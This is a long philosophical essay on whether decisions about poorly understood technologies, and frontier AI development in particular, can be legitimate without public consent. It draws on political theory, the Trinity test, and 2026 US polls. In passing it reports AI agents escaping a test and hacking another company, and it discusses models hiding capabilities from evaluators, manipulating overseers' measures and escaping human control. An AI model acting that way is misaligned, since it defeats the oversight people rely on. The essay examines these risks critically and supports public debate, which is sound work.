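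Nobody could have told the weaver about global warming, though. According to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, the Earth had warmed by 1.4°C above pre-industrial levels by 2025. Roberts calls burning fossil fuels a gigantic, unintentional geoengineering experiment, and notes that particles from the smoke have masked around half a degree of warming. The first mill owners are like Dougherty's researcher of 1900, who couldn't have warned a patient about radium, but a coal company that knows the climate science is more like the researcher of 2000, who could have.

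Most people now would probably refuse to go back to preindustrial life. Like the implant users' gladness, this is weak evidence that the change was worth it, because industrial society helped form the values they judge it by. Gains that people would have recognised beforehand are better evidence. A mother in 1750 who had buried three of her children would not have needed new values to want medicine that might have saved them.

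Industrialisation also allowed comparison, because it took generations and reached some countries long before others. Outsiders could see what it did to their neighbours and sometimes adopt the railways without the working hours. The town's compound would allow much less comparison, and a change that reached the whole world in a few years would allow almost none.

Industrialisation is weak evidence that large changes turn out well without consent. It is only one case, the people judging it were shaped by it, and the harm from the warming it caused is still growing. The impossibility of asking everyone also doesn't excuse what individual employers did. A mill owner who knew that cotton dust was damaging the spinners' lungs could have told them without needing the whole country's agreement.

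## Legitimate decisions about capabilities that nobody understands

Nobody could have collected informed consent to industrialisation, and a town can't require it for decisions about its water without giving every resident a veto. But governments often have the right to decide for people who never agreed. Few voters can explain how vaccines work or how interest rates affect prices, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes vaccination programmes or central banks illegitimate. It may therefore seem odd to object to voters' ignorance when the council is considering a capability that nobody understands.

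### What makes up for voters' ignorance

Voters can leave decisions about vaccines to others partly because somebody understands vaccines. Immunologists can explain how a vaccine works, and rival researchers have a motive to find errors in their explanations. People who know no immunology can still check the results by comparing how many vaccinated and unvaccinated children catch measles. A regulator can also reverse the decision by withdrawing a vaccine, though not for people who have already had it. Voters can delegate monetary policy partly for similar reasons. Economists study it, and legislators can see whether inflation is on target and can change the central bank's mandate or replace its governor.

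A decision to use a technology can usually be legitimate even if people cannot understand the technology, cannot reverse the decision, or cannot check the results, as long as they can do the other two. Surgeons in the 1840s barely understood how ether worked, but they could see that patients slept through operations and woke up afterwards, and they could have stopped using it. A dam that floods a valley is practically irreversible, but engineers understand dams and can inspect older ones. Checking is the hardest to do without. Nuclear waste has to stay in place for up to 10,000 years, and van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, points out that fifty years of running reactors is very little experience by comparison. A government that buries the waste is relying on geologists' understanding, and perhaps on being able to dig it up again.

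Reversibility can even substitute for understanding. Suppose Ruth's town is considering a ten-year project that nobody understands. It is equally likely to do 10 points of good a year or 20 points of harm a year. If the council can't stop it, the expected result is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−200) = −50

If the council can check after one year and stop a harmful project, the expected result is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−20) = 40

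Nobody knows any more at the start, but being able to stop has turned a bad gamble into a good one. This depends on the checking, though. If the inspectors have only an even chance of noticing the harm, and no second chance later, the result is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × (−200)) = −5

An off switch is worth little to people who can't tell when to use it.

Suppose a company offers the town a machine that designs water additives by methods that no chemist, including the company's own, can follow. The first additive removes lead, which anyone with a testing kit can confirm. The second is permanent, and its main effects will take thirty years to appear. All three supports are missing for the second additive, so the council has only its procedures and whatever reasons it can give for acting in ignorance.

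### Reasons that citizens can follow

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if officials exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Officials must also justify their use of power by *public reason*, meaning reasons open to every citizen. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes two ways a machine could make such justification impossible. The machine's reasoning is *opaque* if people lack the tools to inspect it, and *incomprehensible* if they couldn't follow it even with full access.

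Judges in Wisconsin used COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, although its developer kept its workings secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court let them keep using it as a source of information, with warnings about its limitations, but ruled that it could not determine a sentence. COMPAS was a simple statistical model, so only the developer's secrecy kept people from understanding it. More openness wouldn't help with the additive machine, because nobody can follow its reasoning.

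But the council can explain its own decision. It can tell residents, in terms they understand, that nobody knows how the additive works, that the lead has gone, and that the next product would be permanent. So a decision about something nobody understands can still rest on public reasons, as long as nobody claims to know more than they do. A resident with a great deal to lose could nevertheless understand those reasons and reasonably reject them.

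### Why knowing best does not settle who decides

The company might say that it should decide because its engineers know the machine best. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor who knows more medicine than the patient still needs the patient's consent to operate. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, but Estlund denies that expertise alone can provide one. Even if the pope has a direct line to God, it doesn't follow that a government may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Estlund thinks a political justification must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, which exclude crazy and vicious ones but include many that are mistaken.

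The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought that Estlund's appeal to general acceptability was nearly circular. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues more narrowly that Estlund's argument doesn't block every form of rule by the knowledgeable. These objections have some force where real experts exist. They don't help the company much, because its engineers know how they built the machine but not what its second additive will do.

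Estlund's own defence of democracy is harder to apply to this case. He asks why we don't settle political questions by flipping a coin, which is fair and much cheaper than an election. He answers that we expect voting to do better than chance, and compares it to a jury trial. A jailer shouldn't free a convict whom he privately believes innocent, because trials tend to reach the right verdict, which gives even their mistakes some authority. If juries convicted people at random, it would be hard to see why anyone should defer to them.

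Residents' guesses about what the additive will do in thirty years may be no better than chance. They can probably do better on other questions, for example whether the company has been honest and whether the town's problems are bad enough to justify a gamble. A vote on whether to take an unknown risk therefore has a better claim to authority than a vote on whether the additive is safe.

Fabienne Peter's *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (2019) gives the best reply to the worry that ignorance makes a decision illegitimate. She thinks expertise can support authority, but only if an instruction also activates a reason that people already have. A financial adviser who knows how you should save for retirement is only giving advice. An official who tells everyone to drive on the left can have authority, because drivers already have a reason to coordinate and now know how. But expertise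 often can't settle complicated political questions, and it would be absurd to call every decision about them illegitimate in those cases. Two people who can't tell which of them is right can appoint an arbitrator and hold each other to the result, and Peter thinks citizens can be accountable to one another in a similar way.

If she is right, the council may be able to make a legitimate decision about the machine even though nobody understands it. A company that installs the machine without asking can't rely on her argument, because the residents have not accepted any procedure under which the company decides for them. She also holds that an authority loses legitimacy by disregarding available expertise. The chemists' expertise includes knowing that they can't predict the result, and the council would have to take that seriously. It is less clear how far an arbitrator's authority extends,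 since people who agree to let an arbitrator settle a boundary dispute have not agreed to let her put both houses at risk.

### A record that people can check

Perhaps the council could trust the machine as people trust a doctor whose patients keep getting better. Joseph Raz's "service conception", which he defends in *The Problem of Authority*, comes close to this idea. On this view, an authority is legitimate if people comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. They don't have to understand how it reached those directives.

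Two further conditions are that getting the matter right is more important than deciding for oneself, and that people can form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well and doesn't care about the toys has good reason to let the board decide.

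The machine could earn this kind of trust about lead, but even a perfect record would be limited evidence. If 3% of a machine's additives were harmful, it would still have about a 5% chance of producing a hundred harmless ones in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The record would also be weak evidence about a new kind of additive, and no evidence about effects that take thirty years to appear. Rost adds that an agent much cleverer than its overseers could anticipate and influence the measures they use to judge it.

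An additive that changes people's values raises a different problem. Ruth might accept the machine's advice about lead but think she should work out for herself whether to keep loving her choir. Placani argues that a person may have no way to compare the value of acting on better reasons with the value of deciding for herself, in which case she can't tell whether Raz's conditions hold. "The reasons they already have" was also meant to be a fixed standard, but if Ruth's later self has different reasons, the machine could serve one self very well and the other very badly.

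### Power that nobody can contest

Philip Pettit's account focuses more on control than on reasons. He defines freedom as *non-domination*, which means that nobody has the power to interfere with you arbitrarily. A slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could turn cruel. For Pettit, a state's coercion avoids domination only if citizens share control over it equally.

If the company can change the additive's formula from its head office whenever it likes, it dominates the town even if it never does so. The residents don't need to understand the chemistry to avoid being dominated. They need a valve they can close, enough information to know when to close it, and a council they can vote out. Under these conditions, a technology that nobody understands could pass Pettit's test.

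A permanent additive is harder to judge. Like a flooded valley, it isn't an agent, so it can't dominate anyone. But if its users needed an annual antidote that only the company could make, the company would have power over them that they could never remove by voting. Even if a large majority of residents had approved the additive, they would have used their equal share of control to give up control, for their children as well as themselves. Pettit's account gives a strong reason to reject irreversible decisions that give someone such power, but a much weaker reason to reject those that give nobody power.

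### Rule by a superintelligence

Rost applies these ideas to a superintelligence with a limited role in government, such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the role, and must renew it periodically. Rost also assumes that the system is trying to do its job. Even so, Rost finds *structural* failures, which would persist however people built the system, on four of the six dimensions assessed.

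| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Structural failure that calls for new political theory |
| Accountability | The system's reasoning is open, it answers to a forum, and it can face sanctions | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is contested |
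| Non-domination | People can contest its power | Structural failure that calls for new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government can't | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Resilience | Its failures stay contained | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

A central bank that is secretive about its reasoning can still be accountable to a legislature that can replace its governor, so one weak check doesn't make the others ineffective. Rost argues that under a superintelligence the checks would fail together, because each depends on someone being able to judge how well the system is doing.

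Rost considers the objection that standards drawn from democratic theory were bound to give this result, and replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. This only partly answers the objection, because Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the system well enough to sustain the usual checks. It is hardly surprising, then, that those checks fail when the gap is radical. The analysis is more useful for explaining why the checks depend on one another than for showing that any particular system would escape them.

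It also concerns rule by a superintelligence, not the decision to build one. People would make that decision, and other people could understand their reasons, question them and remove them from office. Two of Rost's points still apply. First, several checks depend on one ability, which is a problem for the council too, since it can't reverse a mistake that its inspectors can't see. Second, power can grow by steps that are each properly authorised. If the machine handles the water well, the council may let it handle the hospital, then the schools, much as Ruth accepted ten upgrades that she would have refused as a single operation. People deciding to build something that couldn't later be removed from power would also have to answer the objections to its rule in advance, because objecting later would be ineffective.

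### New technology as a social experiment

Van de Poel proposes treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and asking when such experiments are acceptable. He starts from David Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it may be so entrenched that changing it is very hard. Better forecasting helps only up to a point, so van de Poel recommends introducing the technology gradually and learning along the way.

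He rejects informed consent as the test, partly because of the veto problem and partly because the information a rational person would need may not exist. He instead proposes sixteen conditions derived from the ethics of medical research. Experimenters should first use other reasonable means of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests. They should then start small, monitor the effects, contain harm as far as they reasonably can, and be able and willing to stop. Democratically legitimate bodies must approve the experiment. Since a majority might sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit, those affected should also be informed, have influence over how the experiment runs, and be able to withdraw. Vulnerable people should get extra protection, and irreversible harm should be compensated.

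This advice works well for the lead-removing additive, because the council could begin with one street, test the water every week and switch the machine off if anyone fell ill. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the same framework to AI at work, where an employer can often try a system in one office first.

Some of the conditions are less satisfactory. Van de Poel asks only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit, because nobody has the figures needed to weigh benefits against risks. That is a weak requirement when the possible harm is enormous. The right to withdraw is also hard to apply to the collective risks that led him to give up on informed consent, since nobody can withdraw from a nuclear meltdown. He describes the conditions as binding unless stronger moral reasons override them, which is sensible in general but lets a council waive them whenever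 the promised benefits look large enough.

They fail almost entirely if the first large step is irreversible. Starting with one street doesn't help if the additive spreads through the groundwater, or if its important effects appear only once a whole region is using it. Kroes, in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, observes that if introducing a technology is a real experiment, people should in principle be able to stop it. By that standard, releasing something that can't be stopped isn't an experiment, however carefully people watch the results.

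Monitoring fails in a different way if the technology changes the monitors. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* lists "moral learning" as a benefit of van de Poel's approach, since people may find out how new technologies alter the balance between their values. But if the council's inspectors drink the treated water and conclude that friendship matters less than they thought, their verdict is as hard to interpret as the implant users' gladness. According to the *Editors' Overview* of a collection on experiments with new technologies, Kroes argues that "control" loses its standard meaning in experiments on systems of people and technology. In the council's case, the people in control are also among the experiment's subjects.

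The council could write down in advance which results would count as failure, and make the licence expire unless it is renewed by a vote of people who haven't drunk the water. Such a vote is possible only while some people are still unchanged.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In July 1945, American scientists exploded the first nuclear weapon in the New Mexico desert, in the Trinity test. During the project, the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that the heat of a bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If this released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, another senior physicist, reportedly said that work on the bomb should stop if there was even the slightest chance of this.

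In Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe recalls that he never believed an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire, and that Emil Konopinski's calculations showed it to be "incredibly impossible". He also remembers Enrico Fermi trying to relieve the tension by offering bets on whether the Trinity test would do it.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a report dated August 1946, which may not match the reasoning of 1945 exactly. They compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Where they lacked measurements, they deliberately overestimated the danger. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so in one version of the calculation they assumed a reaction whenever two nuclei touched. They still found that the air would lose more energy than it gained.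 But they admitted that the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, and they couldn't quite exclude some other way for the air to burn.

Of the three supports, Trinity had only understanding. Nobody could check the prediction except by exploding a bomb, and nobody could have reversed a mistake. The calculation therefore had to be extremely reliable. Suppose the physicists were 99.9% sure that it contained no serious error, and that if it did, the chance of ignition was 1 in 1,000. The overall risk would be

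0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in 1,000,000

With about 2.3 billion people alive, that is 2,300 expected deaths. These figures are invented, and Bethe would have put the risk far lower. They show that when everyone's life is at stake, a small doubt about the argument can matter more than the tiny probability the argument gives.

Later work showed that the physicists were right. In 1979, scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory concluded that no nuclear explosion could ignite the air. They also found that the oceans would burn only if they contained about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb. But the good outcome at Trinity is poor evidence that the decision was well made, because if the air had ignited, nobody would have survived to learn from the mistake.

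Being correct about nitrogen also didn't give the physicists the right to decide for everyone. The former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg has argued that there is no evidence they ever put the question to the civilian authorities. Wartime secrecy ruled out a public vote, but it didn't prevent anyone from telling the president. The test also fell short of van de Poel's condition on laboratory work, because the crucial nitrogen reaction was still unmeasured a year later.

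The risks of a capability that nobody understands would be harder to assess than those of the Trinity test. The physicists were asking about one possible disaster, and the forces between nuclei were already among the best understood in physics. Nobody could write a similar report about the machine's second additive. Still, a rule against ever taking a step whose consequences people can't fully imagine would go too far. In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, who admitted that nuclear physics wasn't his field, worried that an underwater test might ignite the sea, and argued that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what happens in new territory. He was wrong about the sea, and his argument would apply to almost anything new.

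### The cost of refusing

Refusing a technology can also kill people. If Compton's rule had ended the bomb project in 1942, and Germany had then built a bomb first, the people killed by the German bomb would have been victims of that caution. This argument was much weaker by the time the bomb was tested, since Germany had surrendered two months earlier. In peacetime the victims are usually patients who die before a treatment arrives. Van de Poel raises a similar concern when he objects that a veto can block a project however large its benefits.

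Suppose the machine could design a cure for a disease that kills a million people a year, and the council proposes to spend five years studying the machine first. The delay would cost five million lives. If the machine might also kill all of the roughly eight billion people now alive, the delay is worth that price only if it reduces the chance of this by more than

5 million ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 1,600

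That is a small reduction, so it could easily justify a long delay. But for a machine that nobody understands, nobody can say whether five years of study would reduce the risk by 1 in 100 or not at all, so supporters and opponents can each choose a number that suits them.

The council might answer, as Ruth's surgeon could, that it needs permission to act but not to hold back. That is true of its own actions. But if it also forbids the company to run the machine elsewhere, or forbids dying patients to use the cure, it is coercing people who haven't agreed to the ban, so the ban needs legitimacy too. A ban will often be easier to justify than a permanent additive because a later council can lift it, though that won't help patients who die in the meantime.

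Estlund asks whether a refusal, like consent given under threat, could sometimes be void. If so, a resident who refused for a sufficiently bad reason might count as having consented. This doesn't help the patients, because someone would have to know that a refusal was wrong to void it on that ground, and nobody knows that about refusing the second additive. A resident who says that she won't risk a permanent change on a guess has given a reasonable answer, even if the additive would in fact have saved her neighbour.

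If the council refuses, the neighbour can still ask it to say what evidence would change its decision, fund research that might produce that evidence, and set a date for deciding again.

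## The argument that AI is being developed without public consent

Several companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and critics object that the public never agreed to this. The machine that nobody understood at least needed the town council's approval, and residents could vote the council out.

The objection combines two complaints. The first is that developers are exposing people to a possible catastrophe without asking them. The second is that even if nothing goes wrong, AI may change how people work, govern themselves and spend their days, again without asking them. Ruth can refuse the brain implant, but she would have no say if AI systems learned to interpret in court better and more cheaply than she does. Even if trials went more smoothly and nobody got hurt, she would lose work she loved. A developer who proved that its system was safe would answer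 the first complaint but not the second.

### Risking other people's lives

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in the back of a taxi. A bridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release a model called GPT-5. He thinks Altman has even more reason for restraint, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the AI's risk, the stakes are vastly greater, and the driver, unlike Altman, asks the people he would put at risk.

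The larger stakes could also favour Altman, since the possible benefits are larger too. If one passenger were dying and needed to reach a hospital, jumping the bridge might be reasonable, and people who want faster AI tend to see the situation that way. OpenAI did release GPT-5 that month, and no catastrophe followed. That is weak evidence about whether the gamble was acceptable, because 99 out of 100 taxis would clear the bridge.

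Häggström also discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for the highest chance of human extinction that a person would accept in return for AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%, because other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might help with them. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would have about a 49% chance of surviving 35 releases (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49), so a person who accepts the risk of one release has not thereby accepted the risk of the whole series.

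Häggström puts the current risk in double digits, and he cites an estimate of 10 to 25% by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, sees a more than 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade. These are personal judgements and may be far too high, but the complaint about risk doesn't depend on their being right. If a taxi driver tells you he thinks the jump has a 10% chance of killing you, you can object to his trying it even if you think he is exaggerating. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* argues that when people say in public that their own invention might kill everyone, the sane response is to report them to the authorities.

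### From informed consent to an informed electorate

Häggström considers the apparent implication that Altman needs Häggström's informed consent to risk his life, but rejects it because of Hansson's dilemma, in which either everyone has a veto or no one has a right to opt out. He concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't suit engineering on this scale.

He thinks the companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent" before going ahead, partly because even a successful outcome would upend the labour market and the rest of society. Getting that consent would take elections centred on AI risk and voters who knew a good deal about it. He wrote in August 2025 that neither existed.

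Häggström describes something closer to legitimacy than to consent, since people who voted against the project and lost would still be exposed to it. In his view, the companies don't need his permission, but they do need permission from some body with the right to decide for him. It is hard to say which body that is. About 155 million people voted in the US presidential election of 2024, roughly 2% of the world's population, and the effects of an AI that escaped human control would not be confined to the United States. Häggström wants strict regulation first in the United States, where the leading companies are, and then binding international agreements. That order makes practical sense, but a farmer in Kenya has no more say in American elections than in OpenAI's decisions.

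It is also unclear what anyone could tell voters about the risk. Companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make weapons of mass destruction. Häggström thinks these tests fail because no finite set of them can cover everything a model will meet in use, and because a clever enough model might hide what it can do. He adds that testers have to run the model to test it, which is already dangerous if it is good at manipulating people. Like the council with its additive, officials could still honestly tell voters that nobody knows how large the risk is.

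### Transformation when AI works as intended

In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) worry mainly about transformation. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any cognitive function at least as well as the median human. They say that building AGI is a choice, and that a few people at very few companies are making that choice. Public debate has concentrated on "guardrails", rules that limit the harm AI does. Lazar and Pascal also want a "democratic greenlight", a decision about whether to build AGI at all. They point to human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back.

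Lazar and Pascal call it self-evidently undemocratic for companies to pursue AGI on their own authority, but they need to explain why AGI is different from other products. Democracies let companies launch most products without a vote, including the smartphone, which changed daily life a great deal. Legislators can also regulate AI whenever they like, and one could take their inaction as permission.

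Lazar and Pascal's best explanation concerns government. A system better than most people at cognitive tasks would probably also be better at designing and enforcing rules. Clubs, schools, workplaces and public agencies would all have a strong incentive to let it do so, and later to let it choose their priorities. People would hand over power without a rogue AI having to seize it. Engineers could build in controls, but Lazar and Pascal cite decades of work on automation to argue that people can't be relied on to step in at critical moments once a machine has taken over a task.

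This answers the comparison with smartphones fairly well. However much smartphones changed people's lives, voters could still restrict them afterwards. If AGI gradually took over the work of governing, legislators who had waited might no longer be able to do much about it. The prediction may be wrong, since voters might insist on human judges and ministers however well the machines performed. But there is a fair chance that it is right, which is a good reason to ask the public early.

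### Whether people consent by using AI

Using an AI product implies only limited consent, though defenders of the AI companies sometimes say that people consent to AI by using it. ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch, but a father who asks a chatbot for a shopping list permits the company, at most, to run that service for him. He hasn't agreed to a plan to build a machine that outperforms every human, just as a man who lets a physician examine him for cancer hasn't agreed to be touched for some other purpose.

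Many users also know little about the burdens AI places on other people, such as its energy use. Some use it because they would fall behind their colleagues if they didn't. That pressure makes their use poor evidence that they approve, even though it isn't coercion in the usual sense, since no one is threatening them. Many young people similarly say they feel they have to use social media but wish nobody had invented it.

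A catastrophe would also harm people who have never used a chatbot. The number of users shows that many people find the existing systems valuable, which is a reason to keep them available. It is much weaker evidence that those people want a successor smarter than themselves.

### Whether anyone could agree to something unpredictable

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and a co-author argue that nobody can control an AI capable of improving itself. They say people would have to explain and predict its choices, then verify the explanations and predictions, which they can't do reliably even for today's systems. In *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy adds that any program used to verify an AI is itself software that someone has to verify. He thinks more work might raise our confidence to 99.9%, but never to 100%. He imagines a system that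 makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years. That is about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions, so even an error rate of one in 10¹⁸ would produce about three errors, and a single error might be enough to cause serious harm.

These claims suggest a stronger argument than Häggström's. If nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do, nobody can understand what they would be agreeing to, so no vote or consultation could produce informed consent.

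As it stands, this argument would rule out valid consent too. Miguel, the lung cancer patient, could validly consent to his vaccine trial despite risks that no scientist suspected, so consent doesn't require the certainty that Yampolskiy says is impossible. With superintelligence, however, people lack even the rough odds that Dougherty's account requires. Well-informed people disagree about whether the danger is negligible or the most likely outcome, so everyone is in the position Ruth was in as the first recipient of the implant. The argument's conclusion about informed consent is therefore probably right, though a council or parliament might still make a legitimate decision without knowing the odds.

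Yampolskiy proposes a pause that would last until developers can explain, predict, control and verify the systems they are building, rather than until a set date. If he is right that they will never be able to, the pause would be permanent. He thinks a permanent pause would sacrifice fewer benefits than people fear, because narrow systems, like the one that predicts how proteins fold, could provide most of them and are easier to understand.

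### Weighing costs and benefits instead

Some supporters of rapid development reject the whole complaint. They say it makes sense to ask whether a person consents to something specific, but not whether a society does. No society consented to farming or to the industrial revolution. They would weigh the harms against the benefits instead, and they expect the gains from faster economic and technological progress to outweigh the danger of AI violently taking power, even counting only people alive today.

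They are right that no society gave informed consent to industrialisation. But if a society can't consent, nobody can defend AI development by saying that society consented to it. Individuals, like the taxi passengers, can still object to the risk on their own behalf without any theory of collective consent.

Weighing risks and benefits also gives different answers for different people. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone in the next ten years and will otherwise cure every disease. A patient with a 60% chance of dying of cancer in that time would have her risk cut to 10%. A healthy ten-year-old's chance of dying by twenty would rise from well under 1% to more than 10%. The child might benefit from the cures later in life, but slower development could also produce them. Adding up everyone's gains and losses doesn't explain why the child should bear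 this risk for the patient.

Critics have proposed a thought experiment to test people who hold this view. A hundred people chosen by lot would spend several months reading and questioning experts, then decide how much risk of violent disempowerment is worth accepting in exchange for faster AI. The test is whether a supporter of rapid development would change his mind if the group came out strongly against going faster.

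He may say he wouldn't. His reasons could be that people tend to think about large policy questions differently from how they think about their own lives, so the panel might not reveal what its members want for themselves, and that a few months isn't long enough to master such a complicated subject. We trust people with doctorates to design vaccine policy, not people who have spent a few months reading about vaccines. He might add that the panel would probably defer to mainstream experts and recommend continuing at nearly the present speed, with somewhat more regulation.

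The reason about people's own lives has some force. Someone might vote against AI research and gratefully take a drug that an AI had designed. The comparison with vaccines is weaker, because AI researchers, unlike immunologists, disagree about whether their field will kill everyone. Technical training also doesn't teach anyone how much risk other people should bear. A supporter who would disregard the panel whatever it decided claims to know its members' interests better than they do, even after months of study. He may know them better, but that wouldn't entitle him to decide for them.

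### Competition with China

President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he fears China would gain the advantage, according to nova.bg's *Според повечето американци изкуственият интелект се развива твърде бързо* (2026), a Bulgarian report on an American poll. On this argument, if the United States stopped developing AI because its public refused it, and China continued, Americans would still face the same risks and many of the same changes, with less influence over them.

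Häggström replies that the argument from competition overlooks how unlikely China's leaders are to be more willing than America's to destroy the world. If a superintelligence would escape control no matter who built it, winning the race would be worth nothing, and both governments would have good reason to stop if each could check that the other had stopped. If the winner could control it, winning would be enormously valuable, and each side might race even though both would be safer if neither did. So the argument will mainly persuade people who already think developers can keep superintelligence under control.

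Even where the argument succeeds, it doesn't mean that anyone has given permission. It is more like the medic's reason for moving the trapped refugee, except that the medic had no way to ask properly, while governments can ask their citizens. Governments can also try to make the emergency less urgent. By early October 2026, China had announced a dialogue with the United States about AI, according to nova.bg.

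### What Americans tell pollsters

Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked into another company. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov poll, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) on one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll asked what AI companies should do next. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) describes a survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette.

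| Source and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News: YouGov, 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Whether to slow or stop AI development | Most wanted to slow it but not stop it |
| The Straits Times: Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September, 1,277 adults online | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: adults, published 30 September | Which of four options comes closest to what US AI companies should do | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
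| Mousicos: Bryson Gillette, late September, 1,000 registered voters | Whether companies should build superintelligence, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% opposed |
| Fortune: AP-NORC, published in October, adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% too fast |

None of these answers is consent or refusal in the medical sense, because respondents spend only a minute or two on the question and their answers don't permit or forbid anything. But refusing requires much less understanding than permitting. People who can't explain how a language model works can still reasonably prefer to wait, so widespread reluctance counts for more than equally widespread enthusiasm would.

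The wording of the questions explains some of the differences between the polls' results. Only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop, while 58% of Bryson Gillette's opposed superintelligence. These results are compatible, because someone can want today's AI to develop more slowly and also want nobody ever to build superintelligence. Of these questions, only Bryson Gillette's was about superintelligence, so it comes closest to the decision the critics have in mind.

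Few of the poll questions mention what people might lose if AI is developed more cautiously. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but didn't ask respondents whether they would wait five more years for a cancer drug. The drawback pollsters mention most is falling behind other countries. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% to stay ahead of other countries. According to elbalad.news' Arabic report on the Quinnipiac poll, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 81% put safety ahead of leading the race, but 69% also thought it important to keep competing with China. Most people in the CBS poll wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China does. So most Americans want both safety and the lead, and choose safety if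 they have to pick, but the polls don't show how much of the lead they would give up.

Chance can't explain results like 55% against 13%, since a random sample of 1,277 people has a margin of error of about three points. The timing is a bigger concern. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and opinions formed during such a month may not last. All of these polls were also limited to Americans.

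The polls also suggest that the public's worries differ somewhat from Häggström's. Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. But 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The poll also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Nova.bg quotes a truck driver in Minnesota who pictures convoys of self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night and says he has no real control over what is happening. He mentions *The Terminator*, but his biggest fear is losing his job.

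### Public buy-in and the developers' mandate

In October 2025, scientists and public figures including Richard Branson and Prince Harry signed a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Fortune (2025) reports that the signatories accuse AI companies of pursuing the technology without broad public consent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed, wants the public to have a much stronger say in decisions about our collective future.

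Scientific consensus on safety would largely answer the complaint about risk. The other condition, public buy-in, is needed to answer the complaint about transformation, because people might not want even a perfectly safe superintelligence running their hospitals and courts.

But the statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in". The phrase could mean 51% in one poll, two-thirds in a series of referendums, or a vote in every parliament. The statement also makes a ban the default, so the ban would last as long as the public stayed divided. That seems right for a step people may be unable to reverse, though the ban, like the town council's, would need a legitimate authority to impose it.

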